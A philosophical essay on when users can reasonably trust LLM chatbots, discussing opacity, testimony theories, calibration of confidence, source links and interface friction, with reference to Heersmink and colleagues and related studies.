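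Goldman's check also covers an expert's interests, which Heersmink and colleagues mostly leave aside. The company behind a chatbot has commercial interests. OpenAI's training summary, for example, mentions partnerships that may include rights to display partners' content to users. This doesn't show that the partnerships distort any answers, but people would want to know about similar ties if their adviser were human, and they can learn about these without understanding the model's weights.

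### Expert appraisal and the responsibility gap

Most people who rely on a thermometer can't explain how it works, but an engineer who understands the design can assure them that it is working properly, and so take responsibility for its readings. Jumbly Grindrod argued that machine-learning systems often lack such a person, because even experts can't fully explain the systems' outputs. He called this an "epistemic responsibility gap".

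According to Heersmink and colleagues, no expert can vouch for a chatbot's answers in general, though a historian can say whether a particular date is right and an LLM researcher can describe when chatbots tend to hallucinate.

Engineers can explain how a thermometer works, which gives people reason to trust it, but a good track record can also justify trusting an instrument that nobody fully understands. For example, if independent experts had thoroughly tested a chatbot on drug interactions, they could vouch for its answers on that subject without knowing how it produced them. Testing leaves the largest gap when people use a chatbot for everything, because no set of tests can cover every question.

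Heersmink and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, will make chatbots less opaque. They cite a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who broke down the internal activity of a small language model into features that are easier to interpret. Finding such features is a step towards explaining a chatbot's answer, but showing that the chatbot is trustworthy in general would take far more.

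*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) describes two other methods, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the output. Developers can test such an explanation by hiding the features it highlights and seeing whether the system's performance drops. They can also alter one feature and check whether the output changes, or compare the results of several methods.

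These techniques suit a system that sorts images or medical records into categories, but they would probably explain less about a chatbot's factual errors. The question "When was the Mona Lisa painted?" contains nothing that points to the nineteenth century, so scoring its words would not reveal why the chatbot answered 1815.

### Checks that work from the outside

Heersmink and colleagues mention two checks that require no access to the model. Users can ask whether an answer is consistent with what they already know, and they can compare it with other sources.

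The consistency check is quick but limited, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. It can also lead a user with a false belief to reject a correct answer that seems surprising.

Cross-referencing is more useful to novices and is similar to Goldman's check of whether a claim fits expert consensus. It works best when the other source is independent. A second chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if both models were trained on the same web pages, because they may repeat the same mistake. Following a chatbot's own link is better, if the user reads the page to check whether it supports the answer.

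Many users say they check what chatbots tell them. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content and 52% chose numbers. There was no detectable relationship between saying they checked and how much they trusted chatbots in general (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

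If that is right, it eases the worry that trust stops people from checking. But the participants were mostly students, largely in technical subjects, and they described their own habits. In the browsing study that Jaidka and Cai report, people hardly ever opened the sources cited in AI summaries, which suggests much less checking. Both findings could be true, since people may check before an important decision and not bother when they are only curious.

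### Does trust require transparency?

Human thinking is opaque too. Nobody can see what happens in a doctor's brain during a diagnosis, and the doctor can't fully report it. Heersmink and colleagues acknowledge this, and Peters makes it central to his argument about AI in science.

Peters replies to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen. As he presents her view, science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their methods, and nobody can take that responsibility for an opaque AI system. Peters answers that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence scientists too, so a standard that rules out trust in opaque systems would also rule out trust in any scientist, which is absurd.

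Peters asks what people want from a human expert. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the amyloid plaques, describe her training and cite her accuracy on earlier scans. These are good reasons to believe her, although they don't reveal everything that influenced her judgement. He thinks developers can offer similar reasons for an AI system. He adds that refusing to hold developers responsible would let them use opacity as an excuse.

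Peters sets demanding conditions. Developers must ensure that their models are accurate, that AI experts have validated them, that scientists have helped to design them, and that someone monitors their performance. Explanations of the outputs must also be sufficiently faithful to how the model really works, and Peters accepts that current explanation methods may fall far short of this. He also suggests that trust should come in degrees, as it does in the 2024 paper's norm of calibration.

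The comparison with the neuroradiologist is convincing for a system with one well-tested task, but less so for a general chatbot. Her record concerns the same kind of scan she is now reading, while a chatbot's record in translation is little evidence of whether its references are accurate. Her colleagues also know roughly where her expertise ends. So Peters gives good reasons to trust some opaque systems, but doesn't show that ordinary users have such reasons to trust ChatGPT.

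Peters's argument doesn't refute Heersmink and colleagues, because they don't say that trust requires full transparency. In their 2024 paper, they argue that chatbots make it hard to carry out Goldman's checks, which he designed for opaque experts. Peters does challenge their further claim that opacity makes a chatbot less trustworthy.

Suppose two chatbots are equally accurate on every topic, but only the first one's developer publishes its training data. If trustworthiness is just competence, they are equally trustworthy, and secrecy only makes it harder to find out how trustworthy the second one is. Reliabilists, who judge a source by how dependably it gets things right, could take this view. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that on a reliabilist account, an AI system's outputs can be justified if it reliably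 tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything. But in their own framework, a trustworthy AI agent must have demonstrable competence that people can verify.

Karen Jones's signalling condition supports Heersmink and colleagues' conclusion, because a chatbot that leaves users guessing about its competence falls short as a trustee. But training data is only one possible signal of competence, and not an especially good one. A company that kept its data secret but published reliable error rates for each subject would help users more than one that released trillions of tokens without comment. So on Jones's account, opacity lowers trustworthiness only to the extent that users can't find out in other ways what the chatbot is good at.

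Kristian González Barman, Nathan Wood and Pawel Pawlowski made a similar proposal in *Beyond transparency and explainability* (2024). They argued that transparency and explainability don't meet the needs of many users, who should instead get guidelines on which tasks LLMs do well, which they do badly and which need more guidance from the user. This would help the user in the invented example, who needs a warning about rare topics far more than a lesson on neural networks. But the guidelines would have to rest on good tests, and someone would have to keep them current. A guide to ChatGPT written in early 2023 would have warned that it couldn't search the Web, which was no longer true within two years.

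## Judging answers that look like testimony, and designing chatbots that help

When a friend says that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, most people take the friend's word for it. Philosophers call it testimony when a speaker tells someone something and the hearer believes it on that basis. ChatGPT can produce the same sentence, but according to Heersmink and colleagues, its answers look like testimony without being testimony. People apply different standards to testimony and to statistical computations, so users who mistake a chatbot's output for testimony may trust it for the wrong reasons.

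The 2024 paper hardly argues for the claim that chatbots don't testify. A footnote in the accepted manuscript refers readers to Grindrod, but the published version omits it. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, sets out the usual reasons. On the standard view, people who testify intend to convey something, are responsible for its truth, and can be trusted in a way that machines can't. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker therefore calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", although passengers can still learn when the next train leaves by listening to them.

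### Two theories of when to believe a speaker

Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, such as evidence that testimony is generally reliable or that this speaker is an expert. Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe a speaker without such reasons, unless there is a defeater, a reason to think the speaker is probably wrong. Tyler Burge, a non-reductionist, holds that people are generally entitled to accept a claim they can understand if someone presents it as true. He argues that an intelligible message indicates a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth.

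Heersmink and colleagues think chatbots raise problems under both theories, so they don't take sides. A hallucination is as intelligible as a fact, so Burge's rule seems to permit believing either. Reductionists require a positive reason to believe testimony, but users can mistake a smooth, confident and consistent answer for such a reason.

A person's confidence is often a good reason to believe them. In an invented example, a colleague is right 70% of the time and sounds confident in 80% of her right answers but only 40% of her wrong ones. In 100 answers, she is confident and right 56 times and confident and wrong 12 times, so her confident answers are right 82% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time but sounds confident in 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Its confident answers are still right only 70% of the time. Someone who trusts them as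 much as the colleague's will overestimate their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

Heersmink and colleagues say that reductionists fare "only slightly better" than non-reductionists, which seems too harsh. A reductionist can explain that the user went wrong by relying on a cue that doesn't track accuracy. A user who relies on good test results has a positive reason to trust the output, whether or not it counts as testimony.

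### Can misplaced trust be warranted?

Heersmink and colleagues say that if Burge's theory is right, the intelligibility of a chatbot's answers gives users "some warrant" for believing them. This is hard to reconcile with their description of users' trust as unwarranted.

The paper suggests in a footnote that more advanced users may know that ChatGPT hallucinates, and that this defeater cancels their warrant. But this solution leaves the warrant intact for novices, who are the most likely to overtrust. Such general knowledge is also probably not enough to cancel a warrant, since people reasonably believe doctors even though everyone knows they make mistakes.

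Another reply is that users never had a warrant, because a chatbot is not a rational source. People wrote the training text, but that doesn't make every answer come indirectly from a rational source, because a model recombines what they wrote. Probably nobody ever claimed, for example, that J. Sutton and P. Levy had written a book together. The bigger problem for this reply is that Burge starts from what intelligibility *indicates*, and indications can be misleading. A driver whose fuel gauge has stuck at half full may reasonably believe it, even though the tank is empty.

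The best solution is to separate whether trust is reasonable from whether it is calibrated. Someone in March 2023 who had never heard of hallucinations may have been reasonable to believe ChatGPT's claim that Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, while trusting ChatGPT too much given its reliability. If "unwarranted" means "miscalibrated", the paper's conclusion still holds. Theories of testimony then help explain why people overtrust chatbots, but aren't needed to show that people do.

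### Rival ways to classify the answers

Freiman proposes the term "technology-based beliefs" for beliefs that people form from natural-language statements with a non-human source, because he thinks neither "instrument" nor "testimony" fits chatbot answers. Philosophers who write about instruments ask whether a fuel gauge works and whether the driver can read it. They say little about the content of sentences, and a chatbot produces sentences that can be sexist or misleading as well as false. Theories of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker.

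This describes chatbots well, but as Iizuka (2024) points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, it doesn't explain when such beliefs are justified. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, later proposed the term "AI-testimony" for output that states something, involves no other human directly, and seems to its audience like a human's output. The last condition makes seeming human part of the definition, while Heersmink and coauthors want designers to weaken that impression.

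Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user treats the chatbot's answer. Users who take it at face value regard the chatbot as a testifier, while users who infer something else from it regard the chatbot as an instrument. Someone who has set a clock ten minutes fast, for instance, sees 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. Similarly, a user who had learned that ChatGPT tended to mistranslate certain English philosophical terms into Japanese could correct the errors.

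Such corrections work only when the errors are consistent. ChatGPT's dates for the *Mona Lisa* varied from one occasion to the next, so no rule for correcting them would have worked. Iizuka's method therefore suits translation better than questions of fact.

For answers taken at face value, Iizuka offers a simple model of filtering. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot is right, and *b* the probability that the user correctly recognises an answer as true or false. The probability that an accepted answer is true is then

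*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, the user accepts 54 of 60 true answers and 4 of 40 false ones, so about 93% of the accepted answers are true. A discerning user can therefore get mostly true beliefs from a fairly unreliable chatbot. But in this model *b* is the same for true and false answers, and novices are probably much better at accepting truths than at spotting errors. If a novice accepts 57 of the 60 true answers and 32 of the 40 false ones, only 64% of the accepted answers are true. Iizuka acknowledges that nobody yet knew how well people can tell true AI answers from false ones.

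Jörg Löschke, a philosopher at the University of Stuttgart, would change the standard instead. The abstract of his talk (University of Stuttgart, *Credible LLMs*) proposes assessing LLMs on credibility rather than trustworthiness, while his slides (Löschke 2025, *Credible LLMs*) propose assessing both. In his terms, trustworthy advisers are reliable and care about the person they advise, while credible advisers know their field and are truthful. An LLM can't care about anyone, but its developers can stop it from nudging users towards a decision, telling them what they want to hear, or claiming expertise it lacks.

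The disagreement with the 2024 paper is partly about wording, because Heersmink and colleagues already define trustworthiness as competence plus signalling, without mentioning goodwill. But the rule against flattery does add something. If a chatbot agrees with its user's mistakes, the consistency check won't catch them, because its answers will always fit what the user already believes. Löschke also argues that people should weigh an AI's advice alongside their other evidence rather than let it replace that evidence, which is a good rule for anyone deciding how much to trust a chatbot.

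### Making it clear that a chatbot is an instrument

Heersmink and colleagues recommend that developers avoid designs that confuse users about whether they are dealing with an instrument or an epistemic agent. A better design would remind users that they are interacting with a statistical model and tell them about its limits. ChatGPT already did some of this in 2023 with phrases such as "as an AI model", but it also referred to itself as "I" and used emojis.

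Later experiments suggest that removing "I" from a chatbot's answers would achieve little, and that a synthetic voice matters more. Reminding people that ChatGPT is an AI is also of limited use, because they already know that when they open it, and the reminder doesn't help them tell whether its next answer is right.

European law has a similar limit. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. It could help someone who phones a company and hears a convincing synthetic voice, but it doesn't require providers to make sure the caller is told how often the system is wrong.

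### Linking to sources

The other recommendation is to let users assess how reliable the answers are. The manuscript mistakenly calls for "increasing the data and algorithmic opacity of LLMs", where the argument plainly requires reducing it, and the published version repeats the mistake. Besides reducing opacity, Heersmink and his coauthors suggest links to sources, confidence scores and a less transparent interface.

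Heersmink and coauthors wanted chatbots to point to source material whenever they present something as true. Links are now common, but people rarely open them. In a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults, which covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, people opened a cited source in only 1% of visits to results pages with an AI summary. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

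That headline is wrong because the 1% is a share of visits, not users. Participants averaged about 77 searches each, so the share who opened a cited source at least once could be far higher than 1%. Pew also didn't assign summaries at random, so some of the difference between 8% and 15% may come from the kinds of questions that trigger summaries. Even so, 1% of visits is very low. A link can correct an error only if someone opens it, and users who don't suspect an error have little reason to.

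Links can also mislead. Jaidka and Cai distinguish systems that retrieve documents and then write from them from systems that write first and attach sources afterwards. The first kind bases its answers on real texts, while the second makes mismatched or invented references more likely. They argue that a fabricated reference is worse than none for users who can't evaluate it.

### Showing confidence

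Users can see a confidence signal without clicking anything. Heersmink and colleagues hoped that chatbots would come to indicate how likely each answer is to be accurate, and cited 2023 research by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark as some evidence that LLMs can learn to recognise their own false outputs.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether such signals help. They measured a calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, the lead author's university reported that people generally overestimated the model's accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). Longer explanations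 made them overestimate it more. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence.

This is the best support for any of the paper's recommendations, because making people equally doubtful of every answer could have narrowed only the first gap.

However, this signal is useful only to the extent that the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which four LLMs and human participants both tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as answering trivia questions and forecasting American football games. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) examined five commercial LLMs and found calibration errors of up to 44%. An error that large could mean claiming 90% confidence while being right 46% of the time.

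Chatbots may also fail to signal uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if all the hedged responses were wrong, 59.5% of its responses were wrong and unhedged.

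How a chatbot expresses uncertainty also matters. People use and interpret the word "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Percentages may suggest more precision than the model has. Ulmer and colleagues think chatbots should imitate some of the ways humans express uncertainty. Jaidka and Cai report that first-person hedges, such as "I am not sure", reduce overreliance more than generic disclaimers do.

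This conflicts with the advice to make chatbots seem less like agents. A developer should probably still keep the human-sounding hedge, because the pronoun seems to have little effect on trust and a well-placed hedge shows users which answer to check.

### Making the tool less transparent in use

The 2024 paper's boldest suggestion is to reduce phenomenological transparency, so that users notice the tool again. Heersmink and colleagues take this idea from Michael Wheeler, who argued in 2021 that AI systems are hard to scrutinise when they are transparent in use. People then don't reflect on the information they receive, so they miss its inaccuracies and biases.

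Wheeler's argument links not noticing a tool to not examining its content, a link the comparison with a telephone lacked. Some experimental evidence supports acting on this argument. Jaidka and Cai describe a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who delayed an AI's recommendation or asked people for their own answer first. These interruptions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but made people less satisfied.

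Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tried a different kind of disruption. They separately showed each of 19 people at their university one GPT-4 response to a question, a set of ten responses, and a set of ten with the similarities highlighted. The number of responses had no statistically significant effect on trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

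The interviews were more informative. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", which was the intended lesson. But another took varied answers as a sign of knowledge, and a third found them lifelike. One participant said they "wouldn't even check Google" if the main answer stayed the same.

That would have been a mistake with the puzzle, because agreement between responses shows that a model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. The puzzle asked which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight name Keira first.

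### The cost to flow

Heersmink and colleagues recommend reminding users of a chatbot's limits, but they admit that these reminders will interrupt the conversation. Flow is part of what makes a chatbot work well, so developers have to balance it against reflective transparency.

The trade-off is narrower than they suggest, because publishing a list of training data or error rates for each subject doesn't interrupt users. How much flow suffers depends on how often, and when, the interface makes users stop and think.

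Jaidka and Cai give the most detailed answer. They argue that disclosure alone fails because links, explanations and confidence signals help only if the user acts on them, and the users most at risk are the least likely to do so. The right design therefore depends on whether users can check an answer and whether they are motivated to.

| Able to check? | Motivated to check? | Main risk | Proposed help |
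|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Little; closest to calibrated trust | Quick ways to verify |
| Yes | No | Complacency, especially under time pressure | A short delay with a preview of the sources |
| No | Yes | False confidence from weak checks, or giving up | A dialogue that guides the user through comparing sources |
| No | No | Believing whatever is fluent | A prompt to evaluate the answer before copying it, or a note on how others checked it |

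Links and similar aids would stay on for everyone. The chatbot would add friction only when a question is high-stakes and the user has been accepting answers uncritically. It would start with a small cue, escalate in steps the user can skip, and stop once the user checks something. For example, it would add friction for someone who asks about drug doses after copying five answers unread, but not for someone asking about the *Mona Lisa* for fun.

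This is a better compromise than slowing everyone down, but it is still mostly a proposal. Jaidka and Cai state eight predictions for others to test, including that friction will backfire with users whose trust is already calibrated and make distrustful users trust even less. They also report that one comparison of messages about social norms found no significant effects, which suggests that notes about what other users checked may not work.

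Jaidka and Cai propose measuring trust by subtracting the proportion of correct answers from users' average confidence, so zero means calibrated trust. But someone who is 90% sure of every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time also scores zero, even with no idea which answers are wrong. Jaidka and Cai recognise this and recommend also measuring whether people accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones.

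Companies may not want to build any of this. Friction works against the engagement that consumer platforms try to maximise, and detecting uncritical users means monitoring their behaviour, which creates a privacy problem. Jaidka and Cai suggest keeping that data within the session where possible. They also think schools, hospitals and governments could demand such features when they buy chatbots, since these institutions face the consequences when their staff or students believe a wrong answer.
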